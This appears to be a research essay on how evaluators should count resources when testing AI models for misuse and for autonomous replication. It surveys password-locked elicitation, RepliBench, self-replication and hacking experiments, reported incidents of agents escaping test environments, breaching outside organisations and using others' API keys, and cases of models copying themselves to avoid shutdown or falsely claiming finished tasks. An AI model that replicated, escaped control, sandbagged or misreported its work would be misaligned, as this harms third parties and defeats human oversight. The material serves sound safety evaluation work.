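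Means and opportunity belong in a resource budget, but motive doesn't, because it concerns the system's goals. Robustness largely determines how long a deployment lasts before someone ends it. METR's conclusion is a judgement based on tests and on what the companies told it. Companies could remove private information from the report, and any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information. METR says none of the removed information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

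### Whether evaluators may fine-tune the model first

In a misuse test, evaluators may fine-tune a model as heavily as the assumed attacker could. An autonomy test has no attacker, and the system begins with its weights as the developer left them. If evaluators train the model before the test, they may be giving it something it would otherwise have had to obtain itself.

Suppose a model can already write working malware but answers poorly whenever a prompt looks like a test. Training that brings out the skill gives the model nothing new, because it could have used the skill outside the test at any time. Now suppose the model can't write malware until evaluators train it on thousands of expert examples. The evaluators have supplied data, compute and expertise, so the test result no longer shows what the model could do with its own resources.

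In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For example, evaluators testing whether a model can translate French words into English may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but they may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

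By design, this definition covers capabilities that a misaligned system could use, or that someone could misuse through a company's paid service. It excludes capabilities that a person with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. Possession is therefore a good standard for an autonomy test but too narrow for the misuse of an open-weight model.

Evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might reveal it. Fine-tuning can substitute for finding that prompt, but only if evaluators can tell whether the training revealed the capability or added it.

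### What password-locked models show

Researchers know of only a few natural cases in which a model had a skill and did not show it. In one, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore created their own cases by training models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For instance, they trained a DeepSeek programming model to copy the poor answers of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B when the password was missing. They then tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning the models on prompts without the password.

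On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have revealed a skill the model already had. Training on problems from one subject also often unlocked the others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. On two of the four main tasks, accuracy rose slightly even when the demonstrations were the weak model's own poor answers.

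Other attempts worked less well. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from a mediocre model left performance below the hidden level no matter how many the researchers used. They point out that this weakens the conclusions from an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

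The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a grader but no good demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in finding faults in code. It did much worse in maths, where the imitated model was so weak that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. This matters for autonomy because evaluators may be unable to demonstrate a task that people do badly or have never done.

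Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, also hid skills behind passwords and compared ways of revealing them. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few examples in the prompt worked fairly well, as did writing the start of its answer for it. Activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals as it runs, was not effective.

These experiments suggest that a model almost certainly had a skill already if it improves a great deal after a handful of examples. The skill may still have been there if the model improves only after hundreds of examples or not at all, as happened in the multiple-choice experiment. The number of examples needed also depends on how the skill came to be hidden. In a toy version of the experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked later.

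Real systems could be harder to unlock than any of these models. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models specifically to be good at most of the hidden tasks, which may have made the skills unusually easy to recover. Their locks also followed a simple rule, whereas whether a real system withholds its best work might depend on context in complicated ways. They did not study models that a developer had deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning.

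### Measuring what the training put in

An improved score can't show by itself whether a skill is new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training doesn't settle this either, so we shouldn't assume that fine-tuning on examples reveals skills while reinforcement learning creates them. It proposes looking at the model's behaviour instead. On this view, training elicits a capability if it makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already reach, and creates one if it expands what the model can reach.

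Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes from its training data. The model predicts the answer to each training example before training on it. The researchers add up how many bits it would take to communicate the correct answers to someone with the same model, which is a small number when the model expects them and a large one when they surprise it. They then subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. With $n$ examples, the result is the *excess description length*:

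$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the code length needed to communicate answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ using the model trained on the first $i-1$ examples, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average code length on new questions.

Suppose the task has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a model that is guessing needs one bit for each answer. If the model works out what to do after three questions and is then always right and certain, its excess description length is 3 bits. If it guesses for the first 600 questions before working this out, its excess description length is 600 bits. In both cases the model starts at chance and ends with a perfect score, so an evaluator who compared only the scores before and after training would see no difference.

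A few bits of information can be enough when the model already has the skill and lacks only a specification of what the user wants. "4" and "a simple addition problem" both correctly answer "What is 2 + 2?", and one example specifies which kind of answer to give. Teaching a new skill usually takes more information, because the skill may have many separate parts. If a task involves 100 concepts and each example shows one of them at random, covering all of them takes about 519 examples on average. Donoway and colleagues predict that the information gained per example rises for a while as the model nears full coverage, and they treat this rise as a sign of teaching.

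Experiments give some support to the idea that revealing a skill takes few resources. *Bits That Count* uses the same measure and reports that, if a model already has the skill, a few bits from a single example can in many cases unlock a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the size of the change to the model. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of a vast number, could eliminate up to half of a pretrained model's shortfall in performance.

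The measure isn't yet suitable for judging autonomy tests. It depends on the training method, so an inefficient method can change the figure even when the skill and data are the same. Donoway and colleagues also give no number of bits at which training stops revealing a skill and starts adding one. And they assume independent questions with known answers, which fits an exam much better than a job in which an agent takes several hundred steps.

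The rule that evaluators may reveal skills but not add them also needs some qualification. If a model isn't hiding a skill but needs a demonstration before it can use it, evaluators who provide one are giving the model help it didn't have. This help is small, though, and an agent with internet access could probably find a worked example itself. An autonomous system may also be able to add a skill, since the agents in PostTrainBench trained small models with one GPU and ten hours.

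Evaluators should consider what resources the system would have needed to do the training itself. They can test the model before and after fine-tuning, and list the examples, GPU-hours and expert labour used. They should count a skill that took three demonstrations as the system's own, but count one that took 10,000 expert examples only if the system could plausibly obtain the examples and compute and then do the training. They can test this most directly by having the agent try.

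### METR's expectation and OpenAI's

Researchers have disagreed about how much fine-tuning would improve agents. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning existing models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if the training had some other aim. Their possible example was the launch version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful than an earlier version. The launch version completed a few more of their 12 tasks, but the agent built on the earlier version could also handle less text at a time, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

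In 2025, Wallace and colleagues left AI self-improvement out of their plan for OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, although it is one of the three kinds of risk that OpenAI's safety framework tracks. They reasoned that the model was not close to the framework's High threshold for self-improvement, and that incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to raise the relevant agentic capabilities much.

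The two expectations conflict less than they seem to. METR was writing about early models that had received little training as agents, while gpt-oss had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. A little more training reveals less when the developer has already brought out most of what a model can do. The two groups also considered different abilities, since earning money and renting servers take different skills from improving an AI system.

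No published study appears to have tested OpenAI's prediction by fine-tuning gpt-oss for self-improvement. The indirect evidence mostly fits the idea that prior training matters. OpenAI's cybersecurity training of gpt-oss achieved little. In PostTrainBench, by contrast, small models that had not gone through the final stage of training improved greatly at function calling, though that is only one of the skills an agent needs.

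Agents have improved a great deal since 2023. Kinniment and colleagues judged that their agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt, whereas METR concluded in 2026 that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. Developers' training probably accounts for some of this improvement, which supports METR's expectation. But the models and scaffolding also changed, so the comparison can't show how much an evaluator would gain by fine-tuning a finished model today.

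OpenAI's reason is plausible for a model already trained heavily as an agent, but it is still a prediction. Evaluators could check it with a short training run on good demonstrations, and stop if the score barely moves. They would have much less justification for skipping this step with a model that has had little agent training.

### Prompts, tools and token allowances

Evaluators also supply resources when they don't train the model. In the 2023 study, the testers gave agents an account with the cloud provider AWS for some tasks, a telephone-service account for another, and an email account and a debit card for a test of phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password). Agents often failed to open accounts by themselves. The testers sensibly provided the accounts so that this one obstacle would not decide every result and they could see which later steps an agent could manage.

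The testers also stepped in when a model refused, replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with one saying that the model would make a plan, and then letting it continue. In one phishing run they did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Kinniment and colleagues say that these edits never added information about the task. The edits therefore made the model more willing to act but not more skilled, whereas the AWS account was a resource.

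A prompt can set up the test scenario or give the system something like a resource. The prompt for one of the agents explained that the model was running inside a scaffolding program, gave the program's location, and set the ultimate goal of gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible. The goal is part of the scenario, since evaluators have to assume some goal to test ability. Information about the system's own software is closer to a resource. Some of the 2023 agents failed because they misunderstood their own situation, in some cases shutting down the process they were running in, so a few lines of explanation could change the result.

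If a developer ships an agent with a browser and a command line, these tools are part of its starting access. If evaluators spend a month building better scaffolding for the test, they have added engineering labour. How much outside help this is depends on whether the agent could have written the scaffolding itself. None of the four agents in 2023 managed to build even a basic agent, so better scaffolding would have been substantial outside help for them.

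Developers charge for model use by the token, a small piece of text. Suppose an agent uses $80 worth of tokens to complete a freelance job that pays $50. It passes a test of whether it can earn money, but if it were running outside the developer, it would lose $30 on each such job and eventually run out of money. For an outside system, evaluators should therefore subtract token costs from earnings. An agent running inside the developer doesn't pay for its tokens, so the relevant limit is how much compute it can use before someone notices.

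There is still a good case for generous allowances. If the agent fails even with them, the claim that it can't do the task is stronger. They also leave room for later improvements, since people often build better scaffolding after a model's release. Kinniment and colleagues advise evaluators to consider the most powerful agents that might come out of a planned training run. Generous allowances also help when evaluators can't test a step for real. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, intercepted the phishing emails and played the victim themselves. In such cases it is safer to assume that the world is favourable to the agent than that the step would fail.

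Giving a system extra resources in a test can cause false alarms, which may lead a developer to spend heavily on safeguards against something the system couldn't have done alone. The extra resources help rule out a danger when the system fails the test, but a success needs further checking.

Evaluators can check which of the resources they supplied an agent needs by removing them one at a time. If an agent installs itself on a server when given a cloud account, they can repeat the test without the account. If it fails only because it can't pass the provider's identity check, the developer may still claim that the system can't replicate on its own. But that claim depends on the identity check, so the developer should state this and repeat the test when the checks or the agents change.

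## What AI agents have managed to obtain

Researchers have often tested whether AI agents can obtain money, accounts and computers. In most of these tests, the researchers had already put the resource within the agent's reach, for example by renting the server it was supposed to break into. A success may therefore show only that an agent can complete one step when someone else has done the others.

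### METR's 12 tasks

In METR's 2023 study, Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks each. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts. In four of these, an agent found a password that the testers had left on its machine. In two, it made a phone call through an account that the testers had opened, and in three it looked something up on the web. None of these successes gave an agent money, an account or a computer that the testers had not provided.

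A few other tasks came closer to testing whether agents could get such things. In one, the agents had to set up a bitcoin wallet. Only one of the four created a wallet, and it then got stuck trying to reach the wallet's login details. In another, they had to get GPT-J, a freely available language model, running on a server rented through the testers' AWS account. One agent started a large server and downloaded some relevant code, but none got the model working. In the phishing task, one agent ignored the email account the testers had given it. It tried to sign up with two web-hosting companies using an email address it had made up, and failed with both.

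None of the 12 tasks required an agent to earn money, although earning money is the first ability in METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation. This made little difference in 2023, when the agents failed at much easier things. Today's agents would probably pass many of the 12 tasks, but even a perfect score would not show that an agent could earn enough to cover its costs.

### RepliBench

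In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a more thorough set of tests, *RepliBench*. It divides autonomous replication into four domains: obtaining resources, obtaining the agent's own weights, replicating onto new compute, and persisting, which means keeping access to that compute and staying out of human control for a long time. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks. AISI's summary lists 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another.

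The resource tasks include opening an account with a cloud provider, sending a bitcoin payment, persuading people to give the agent money, and passing an identity check of the kind banks use. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services where it could. It simulated the cloud provider's verification messages and also the people whom the agents asked for money. An agent that succeeded gained nothing it could spend in the real world.

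AISI tested seven leading models. They were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing a server of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but all of them failed the identity check. AISI concluded that agents would have serious trouble using banks and similar services without human help. It expected later models to do much better on the identity check because image generation had improved since the evaluation.

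The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. These are pass@10 scores, so a model that succeeds 7% of the time scores about 52% if its ten attempts are independent. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for tasks like installing software, which an agent can retry as often as it likes, but generous for some others. A cloud provider that has rejected one application may not look at nine more, and an agent running outside the developer's systems would have to pay for the tokens it used on every failed attempt.

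Other mistakes in the tests could make a model look less capable than it is, because they don't show that it lacked the skill. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue or skipped the parts that seemed unethical.

AISI wants the benchmark to support claims that a model can't replicate on its own. It argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, though a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together. The first half of the argument holds only for the route to replication that AISI had in mind. An agent that can't pass an identity check can't easily rent a server, but it might break into one instead.

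### From under 5% to over 60%

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%.

AISI nevertheless thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If an agent had an independent 60% chance at each of four steps and only one try, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. A real agent could retry some steps, which would raise the figure, but it would also face people trying to stop it.

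The models did best on simplified versions of obtaining compute and money, and worse at replicating onto the compute and keeping access to it. This ranking may partly reflect how AISI built the tests, so obtaining resources may not be the easy part in practice. A simulated cloud provider is a predictable website with no fraud checks, whereas a network of machines in a test environment can fail in most of the ways a real one can. AISI says that models do well on tasks with well-defined interfaces.

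AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model with a perfect score might still be unable to replicate itself, or might not try to. The 2025 figures are also more than a year old. Most of the newer evidence comes from other groups and concerns copying models and breaking into machines more than opening accounts or raising money.

### Copying onto a machine that was already there

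Several of those groups have tested replication from start to finish. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 32 AI systems set up a working copy of themselves at least once in ten trials. The systems built on Mistral Large and on Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded in 70% of trials. One with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in 30%.

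The researchers ran everything on one server with eight GPUs. They divided the server into two containers, which behave like separate computers. The original system ran in one container with seven GPUs, and the copy was to run in the other with the eighth. The agent had to log in to a local service, which would then start the second container. The instructions included the login details.

The agent acquired very little in the step that Pan and colleagues call "resource acquisition". The researchers owned the GPU and had set it aside for the copy, so the agent didn't have to find a provider, pass an identity check or pay. The model's weights were in a folder on the agent's machine, next to scripts for starting the model. The agent still had to log in, transfer the files, work out which software was missing, install it and start both the model and the agent program. The researchers didn't tell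 the agent how to do this, and they had deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of required software.

This is still a fair test of what the agent could do once it had a computer. Some attempts also succeeded in a harder version, where the second container had incomplete software, a restricted network and too little disk space. In another version, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down. In some trials it then copied itself, without being explicitly told to, to a destination the researchers had provided.

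The set-up also helps to explain why these results appear to conflict with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both reported that their models could do only a few of the important steps in replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies failed to bring out all that their models could do. They may be right, but the companies also set a harder task for the first step, getting access. According to Pan and colleagues' own comparison, OpenAI's version of that step involved a bitcoin wallet, and Google DeepMind's involved Google's cloud service.

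The researchers gave systems with large models two hours and the others 40 minutes, and compared this limit to the time before a human supervisor notices that an AI is escaping. Time was therefore the only part of the budget they restricted realistically, although nobody was looking for the copies.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a simulation closer to an agent's ordinary work. An agent manages AI services on a group of computers, while an automatic process regularly shuts some of the services down to free up machines. An agent that starts extra copies of itself in this setting may be exceeding its instructions, but it is using compute that its operator already provides, whereas an outside system would have to find new resources.

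### Breaking into the next machine

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) removed one of the advantages that Pan and colleagues had given their agents. The agent received no login details for the second machine. It had to break in, then copy a model and its agent software there and get them running.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Among earlier models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6%, and GPT-5 in none of 47 runs. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model instead. Some of the Qwen models did copy themselves, and the most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 33% of runs on a single A100 GPU.

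Refusals make a large difference to these numbers. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a copy in only 15% of all runs. Leaving refusals out makes sense in a test of ability, but an estimate of how often a model would replicate in practice should include them.

Air and colleagues supplied both the servers the agents started from and the ones they attacked. Each target had a powerful GPU and an easy, planted weakness, with no other defences. The prompt told the agent to break in, find login details and use them to set up a copy. The agents had to find the weakness, work out how to exploit it, and carry out the rest without help. They gained control of a machine and got a model running on it, which is more than the agents in Pan and colleagues' study obtained.

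Gaining control of a computer was easier than using it. Qwen3.5-122B got full control of the target in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, got control in 36% of runs and never produced a copy. An evaluator who counted a break-in as a gain in compute would have credited the smaller model with compute it could not use.

The researchers also let the copies attack further machines. In one demonstration, they rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and prompted Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second and started a copy there, which did the same to the third, and so on. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. But the researchers had configured each machine so that the target's name led to the next machine in the chain, so the agents did not have to search the internet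 for a vulnerable computer with a suitable GPU.

That search could take up most of a real agent's effort. In the main experiment with Qwen3.5-122B, where the targets were known to be weak, the first step in the chain succeeded in 19% of runs, the second in 9% and the third in 6%. At 19%, an agent needs about five attempts for each working copy, and at 6% about 17. The number of copies keeps growing only if each copy produces more than one successor on average before someone shuts it down.

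Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security who did not take part in the study, doubts that the agents would have enough time. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports his view that even moderate monitoring could make the results look far less frightening in a real company. He points out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every break-in would be easy to notice. His objection holds for well-run networks, but many computers are on networks that nobody monitors. A few of the agents also got the files another way, by downloading the model from the public site Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. An agent whose weights are public doesn't need to transfer them from one victim to the next.

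### Cheaper machines

Computers with a spare A100 are fairly rare, and their owners tend to notice when someone else uses them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) considered whether a model could instead spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes. They concluded that small models may be only months from being able to do so.

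The researchers tested the parts separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the researchers also bought 15 TV boxes at about $55 each and ran a larger model across all of them together. This equipment, worth about $825 in total, produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. That is perhaps 25,000 words, which a person could read in under two hours. An agent running at this speed could still copy files, but it would be slow at anything that needed much reasoning.

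To test spreading, the researchers used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and deliberately left them open to access. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, set up a working model on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other. It installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and ran throughout on a separate server that the researchers provided. Tom's Hardware points out that none of the models that fitted on the devices could reliably complete the sequence.

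Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. If that happens, the missing resource would be smaller than in the earlier studies, because the system would need no money, account or data-centre GPU. The owners of the devices would pay for the electricity. The system would also be hard to switch off, because it would have no central machine. However, Zhou and Freeman expect it to grow slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double, and they had left open every device in their test.

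### Access taken while someone else paid

In all these studies, the agents took over machines that belonged to the experimenters. In 2026, agents also got into other people's systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Earlier in the year, Anthropic said that a preview version of Claude Mythos had escaped from its test environment and gained access to the internet. Air and colleagues note that this escape involved no transfer of weights.

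AISI recorded a milder set of cases when it switched off an unreleased model's safety filters and gave it a hard security challenge. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Waseem Ahmed, an engineer quoted by SecurityBrief UK, stresses that the agent stayed inside its test environment and that its deception came from pursuing the goal it had been set. These results are better evidence of how often an agent oversteps its permission than of how much it can gain by doing so.

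The table below lists the tests and incidents in which agents obtained something, and what people had provided in each. It includes the API keys that agents used without permission in PostTrainBench.

| Test or incident | What people supplied | What the agents obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Cloud, phone and email accounts; a debit card | A bitcoin wallet that the agent could not use; a server rented through the supplied account |
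| RepliBench, 2025 | The test environment and simulated services | Simulated accounts and simulated gifts of money |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | GPUs, weights, login details and a place for the copy | A running copy on the same server |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | All the servers, planted weaknesses and instructions | Control of the target, and a running model there |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Eight open machines and a server for the large model | A small model running on seven or eight machines |
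| PostTrainBench, 2026 | A GPU, ten hours and a harmless goal | Use of paid services through other people's API keys |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | The goal and the compute | Access to another company's systems, and information from them |
| Anthropic's disclosure, July 2026 | The evaluation task and the compute | Access to three organisations' systems |

In the incidents, the agents gained access while their developers or testers kept paying for the compute. An agent that had to buy its own tokens might have run out of money before it gained access, particularly if it needed many attempts. So the incidents are not evidence that a system could fund itself.

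The incidents are much better evidence about an agent inside a company, which already has compute but lacks permission to use certain systems, than about an agent that must obtain its own compute. They show that some agents can get past missing permissions at real organisations, whose defences nobody had weakened for an experiment. The use of API keys in PostTrainBench comes closest to being evidence about both situations, because the keys gave the agents inference that somebody else would have to pay for. That access would last only until the owner checked the bill or cancelled the key.

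### Earning money

To keep running independently of its developer without relying on stolen access, an AI system needs more income than it costs to run. Several experiments have measured how much agents can earn, but most report earnings before subtracting the cost of running the model.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI published in February 2025, consists of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed jobs worth about $400,000 but received no money. OpenAI credited a model with the original price of a job if its code passed the tests or, in jobs that involved choosing between proposals, if it picked the same one as the real manager.

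The $400,000 also doesn't reflect what a freelancer has to do before and after the work. OpenAI supplied the jobs, so the model didn't have to open an Upwork account, compete with other bidders or win a stranger's trust. Nor did it have to deal with a client who changed their mind or wait a month for payment. A system working outside the test would have to do all of this while its server bill grew.

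The Remote Labor Index, released by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, gave agents whole projects from freelancers in fields such as architecture, game development and video. Human reviewers judged whether a client would accept the result. The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the 240 projects. The gap between this result and SWE-Lancer's probably has a lot to do with the type of work, since SWE-Lancer consists of software jobs with clear tests. A self-funding agent could choose jobs that suited it, so it wouldn't need to be good at freelance work in general. Newer models have very likely improved on both results.

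Other experiments have put agents in charge of a small business. In Vending-Bench, from the start-up Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock from suppliers and sets prices. In the first published results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock. Results varied widely between runs, and even good models sometimes lost track of their deliveries and never recovered. The suppliers and customers were also simulated, so here too the agent earned no real money.

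Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the idea in a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In Project Vend, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the stock and prices for about a month in 2025. It started with roughly $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. The companies supplied the starting money, the premises, people to restock the shelves, and curious customers who worked upstairs. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Of the four experiments, this is the only one in which an agent took real payments from customers, and Anthropic still provided the model's inference.

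An evaluator would have to subtract the cost of compute from any of these results to get a budget for an AI system acting on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average gain in Vending-Bench, about $1,700, would rent a machine with eight H100s for a little over three days at the $500 a day estimated earlier, but the simulated business ran for months. A system hosting its own weights has to rent the whole machine, even while it waits for a supplier to reply, whereas a company that serves thousands of users can share one machine among them and charge each only for the tokens they use. The system could cover the rent more easily by taking on many jobs at once, if it could find them.

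Running costs can also fall without any change in the model. AISI found that, on a set of cybersecurity tasks, its best agent software reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that its ordinary software needed. In the earlier example of a $50 freelance job that uses $80 worth of tokens, the same saving would cut the token cost to about $10 and turn a $30 loss into a profit of about $40. The saving may not carry over to other work. AISI's researchers also spent two weeks of concentrated effort on the improved software, which a system that had to fund itself would need to develop or pay someone to write.

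## One definition of capability with two budget rules

An agent that spends $80 on tokens to earn $50 can't support itself, but a criminal who wants the same work done can pay the difference. The model and the job are the same in both cases, and only who pays is different. This suggests that evaluators could use one definition of capability for both misuse and autonomy, with a different spending rule for each. The definition below is an illustration, not a standard that any company or regulator uses.

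### Building the definition

The definition starts with a task, which the evaluator should describe precisely enough for an observer to tell whether someone has completed it. "Get a copy of this model running on a server outside the company" is precise enough. A *plan* is a full course of action for completing the task, including what to buy, what to ask the model and what to do when something goes wrong.

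Few plans work every time, so the evaluator also has to choose a probability of success, $p$. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes a model's reasoning, uses two thresholds. Success is practically impossible below the lower one, which is close to zero, and the model solves the task reliably above the higher one. A company advertising a product should use a high $p$. An inability claim needs a low one, because if 1,000 novices each had a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task, about ten would succeed.

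The budget, $b$, is a list of limits, one for each kind of resource. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines budgets this way, with limits on compute, memory, attempts, wall-clock time and calls to outside tools. For a malicious user, the list also needs limits on money, skill, labour and access. A plan is within the budget only if it stays within every limit.

For misuse, a task counts if some plan that the user could follow with the model completes it with probability at least $p$, spending at most $b$:

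$$C_{\text{misuse}}(b,p) = \{\,T : \text{for some plan } \pi \text{ open to the user, } \Pr[\pi \text{ completes } T \text{ and } S \le b] \ge p\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task and $S$ is what the plan spends on it.

For autonomy, a task counts if a plan that the model chooses and carries out completes it with probability at least $p$, within time $h$. The model begins with starting access $e$, and it can pay for things only from $e$ or from what it has already obtained:

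$$C_{\text{auto}}(e,h,p) = \{\,T : \Pr[\pi_M \text{ completes } T \text{ by } h, \text{ with } S_t \le e + G_t \text{ throughout}] \ge p\,\}$$

Here $\pi_M$ is the model's plan, $S_t$ is the resources the model has used on the task by time $t$, and $G_t$ is the resources it has obtained before then, minus what it used to obtain them.

Under the autonomy rule, the order of events matters. A group with $1 million can spend it all on the first day, but an agent that will have earned $1 million by next year can't spend it today unless somebody lends it the money. Loans count as acquired resources, even when they don't look like loans. For example, a cloud provider that bills its customers at the end of the month is lending them up to a month of computing power.

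The autonomy rule assumes that the model has the goal. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) does the same in its inability arguments, which are arguments that a model would fail if it tried to manipulate people. But the rule still depends on which plan the model picks to pursue the goal.

A user, by contrast, counts as capable if any workable plan is available to them. The difference can be large, because models don't always use their resources well. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives each model a budget to divide among several problems, then compares the results with an ideal division based on the problems the model solved separately. A model's score on a general index of more than 50 benchmarks did not predict how well it divided the budget. In one of the mathematics settings, the model with the highest general score had the largest shortfall, 43.75%, and a mid-ranked model had the smallest,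 4.32%.

As a result, a bigger budget can make an AI system less capable, because the system may use the extra badly. This can't happen to a user, who can leave the extra unspent. In Wiedmann and colleagues' astronomy test, agents did worse when they had access to a weaker model, because they kept consulting it. So an agent that fails with generous starting access would probably, but not certainly, fail with less.

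### When one test covers both

Suppose that a task is beyond a user with budget $b$. Evaluators would like to conclude that it is also beyond the model acting alone, because they could then skip a second test. They can do so under three conditions:

- For every kind of resource, what the model starts with and what it could obtain by time $h$ add up to no more than $b$ allows.
- The user has at least as much time as the model, and the same kinds of access.
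- The user could follow any plan that the model could.

To see why, take any task that the model can complete alone with probability at least $p$. Its plan can spend only what the model has, so

$$S_h \le e + G_h \le b$$

The user could follow the same plan but pay for things directly instead of earning the money first. The user would then complete the task with at least the same probability, so every task in $C_{\text{auto}}$ is also in $C_{\text{misuse}}$, and a task that is beyond the user must be beyond the model. The argument still works if evaluators set a lower $p$ for misuse than for autonomy, but it can fail if they set a higher one.

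The third condition fails if the model can produce a plan but won't use it for the user, even though the user can give the model the goal and let it run. A model that refuses a request, or deliberately answers badly, might do better when pursuing a goal of its own. Evaluators therefore have to remove refusals and bring out hidden skills before they can rely on a failed misuse test. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with password-locked models suggest that fine-tuning often does this, but not always.

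Establishing how much the model could obtain is harder, because the answer depends on what the model can do. An evaluator who doesn't know whether an agent can pass a bank's identity check can't say whether it would have $500 or $500,000 by the deadline. A short deadline helps, but the evaluator then needs evidence that someone would stop the agent by then. The agent's access may also grow without any effort on its part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that operators may expand a system's role after deployment. An evaluator who relies on limits set at the start therefore has to check that they are still in force.

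The converse is false. A user may still be able to complete a task that the model can't complete alone. The user may have more money, or a passport and a laboratory. They may also notice a mistake that would have ruined the model's plan, or start with a better plan. Instructions helped the promoter agents far more than extra time did, so a user who knew the method could help a great deal without spending anything.

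The result also does not hold for an AI system running inside its developer's organization if the user's budget leaves out what the system can reach there. A user cannot buy an agent's permission to read unreleased code or start jobs on the developer's cluster, so a failed misuse test gives evaluators no evidence about tasks that depend on either. Evaluators could add both permissions to the user's budget, but they would then be testing a malicious employee rather than an outsider.

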